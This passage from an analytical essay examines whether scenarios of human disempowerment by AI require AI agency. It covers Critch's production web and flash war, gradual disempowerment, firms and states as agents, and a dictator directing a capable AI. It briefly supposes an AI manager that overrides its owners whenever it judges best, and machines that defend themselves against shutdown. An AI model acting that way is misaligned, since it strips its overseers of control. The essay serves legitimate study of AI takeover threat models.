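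Kulveit and colleagues answer that an automated police force and army could predict and suppress unrest, though Jedlička considers this answer too brief. If so, people would have to resist while their work was still needed, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and a mutiny needs human soldiers. They might well do so, since Jedlička notes that many of those now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

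Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could also make things worse. Opposing blocs might automate their security forces to get ahead of each other. Differences between countries protect people only if cautious countries can stay cautious, and they can't in Critch's variant with competing regulators. Jedlička says that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He makes a smooth, uncontested slide into disempowerment look unlikely, but he doesn't estimate how often people would win.

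### Taking agents out of the story

Whether the production web depends on agency can be tested by replacing its members one kind at a time.

If programs that follow fixed rules replaced the AI managers, they could reorder steel when stocks run low and pay the supplier on time. But, as with Ellen's self-sustaining machinery, something has to reorganise production when conditions change, and fixed rules can't do that. The firms would have to rehire people, who would regain their influence and could refuse to cooperate. The web would stop being self-sufficient at step 3 of the story, so the story needs systems that plan competently for long periods.

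The planners can be restored without including any AI that aims to harm people or have power over them. Each system then aims only to fill its firm's orders within the law. One buys farmland for a solar plant because it can pay more than the farmer, another buys the water rights, and a third builds a factory upwind of a town and pays the small fine. The web continues much as before, because people lose land, water and clean air through a series of ordinary purchases.

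Finally, if the planners had a strong concern for people in general and the authority to act on it, the web would probably stop or change course, since a manager like this would refuse the water rights or press for a treaty. But a board that had to keep up with its rivals might not buy such a manager, and a manager that overrode its owners whenever it thought this best would raise the worries about control that the standard argument describes. The story therefore depends on competent systems that lack either the wish or the permission to protect people, though they need not be malicious.

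The argument for gradual disempowerment requires even less agency. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that replaces human work, and K. Eric Drexler's collection of separate services might do this without containing a general agent. Some people would still have to direct the services and decide what to produce, so most of humanity might lose its influence to a small group of other people. That loss would be serious and might last, but the people in charge could in principle be persuaded, outvoted or overthrown, and they would have their own reason to keep the air breathable.

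### Firms and states as agents

Even if no AI seeks power, firms and states may. A firm makes forecasts, chooses among plans by their expected profit, and can keep the same aim for decades while all its staff change. This behaviour fits the strong sense of goal-directedness better than that of most present AI systems. Many states also try to survive and gain influence over their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier description of corporations as machines that enforce a "singleness of purpose". By the predictive standard that Carlsmith applies to AI, it would be odd to deny that such organisations are agents.

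This needn't undermine a goal-free version, and it makes the argument easier to believe, since nobody has to speculate about whether firms seek profit. But a firm normally pursues its aim through people who have other aims as well. A manager may refuse to poison a river because her children swim in it, or because she doesn't want to go to prison. Shareholders also care about more than the share price. One participant in the discussion of Critch's story pointed out that maximising share value is different from benefiting shareholders.

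Critch's story removes most of these people by step 4. After that, the aim he loosely describes as "maximising production" exists mainly in what he calls large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices. If those networks keep producing for decades despite any obstacle, they are AI systems with goals in the strong sense. Unlike in the standard argument, the goal came from human competition and not from an accident of training, but by step 6 the danger comes from agents that people can't redirect.

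Kulveit and colleagues' account of states also changes between its relative and absolute versions. In the relative version, officials delegate a lot to AI by following its advice, and gradually stop listening to voters. In the absolute version, a state optimises for its own persistence and may treat its citizens as threats to manage. Such a state is an agent that seeks power over people, even if its parts are routine administrative systems.

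In Critch's variant with competing regulators, people provide some of the defense of the "well-defended" facilities. Governments give up on closing the firms because that would mean civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them for food and heating. This supports a goal-free reading, but only while there are enough such people, and they would presumably change sides when the food ran out. After that, either the machines defend themselves or somebody manages to switch them off.

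### People who cause the harm themselves

In another kind of story, human intentions cause the catastrophe directly. In Critch's *flash war*, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate because they have public orders to obey the alarm. Everybody dies in both. The systems could be as simple as smoke detectors, since they only have to report an attack. The goals belong to the governments, which wanted to deter each other and built institutions that left no time to check. Of Critch's stories, this one depends least on AI agency, but also least on AI, because a faulty radar could cause the same war.

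A malicious person could also supply the planning that an AI lacks. Carlsmith's argument requires advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness in the same system. But a system could excel at hacking, engineering and persuasion while making no plans of its own, and a would-be dictator could decide what it should attack, when to hide and whom to bribe. Stuxnet, the sophisticated computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked roughly like this, with people doing the planning. A catastrophe of this kind could come sooner than one that depends on AI with its own aims, because it requires less of the AI.

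The instrumental convergence thesis applies at least as well to people as to machines, and many people in history have sought power over everyone they could reach. But dictators have always been constrained by their need for other people, such as generals, who might refuse an order. The automated security forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remove that constraint, so gradual delegation could make a deliberate seizure of power much easier even if delegation never caused a catastrophe by itself.

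This version has no power-seeking AI, but the dictator and the AI together have every property on Carlsmith's list. Defenders could have an advantage they would lack against a single AI agent, because the dictator has to communicate with the system, which leaves traces for investigators, and can personally make only a limited number of decisions. If holding power takes 10,000 strategic decisions a day at ten minutes each, making them would require about 140 people working twelve-hour days. A government could find 140 loyal staff, but a lone conspirator would have to leave nearly all of those decisions to the AI, which would then be doing the planning.
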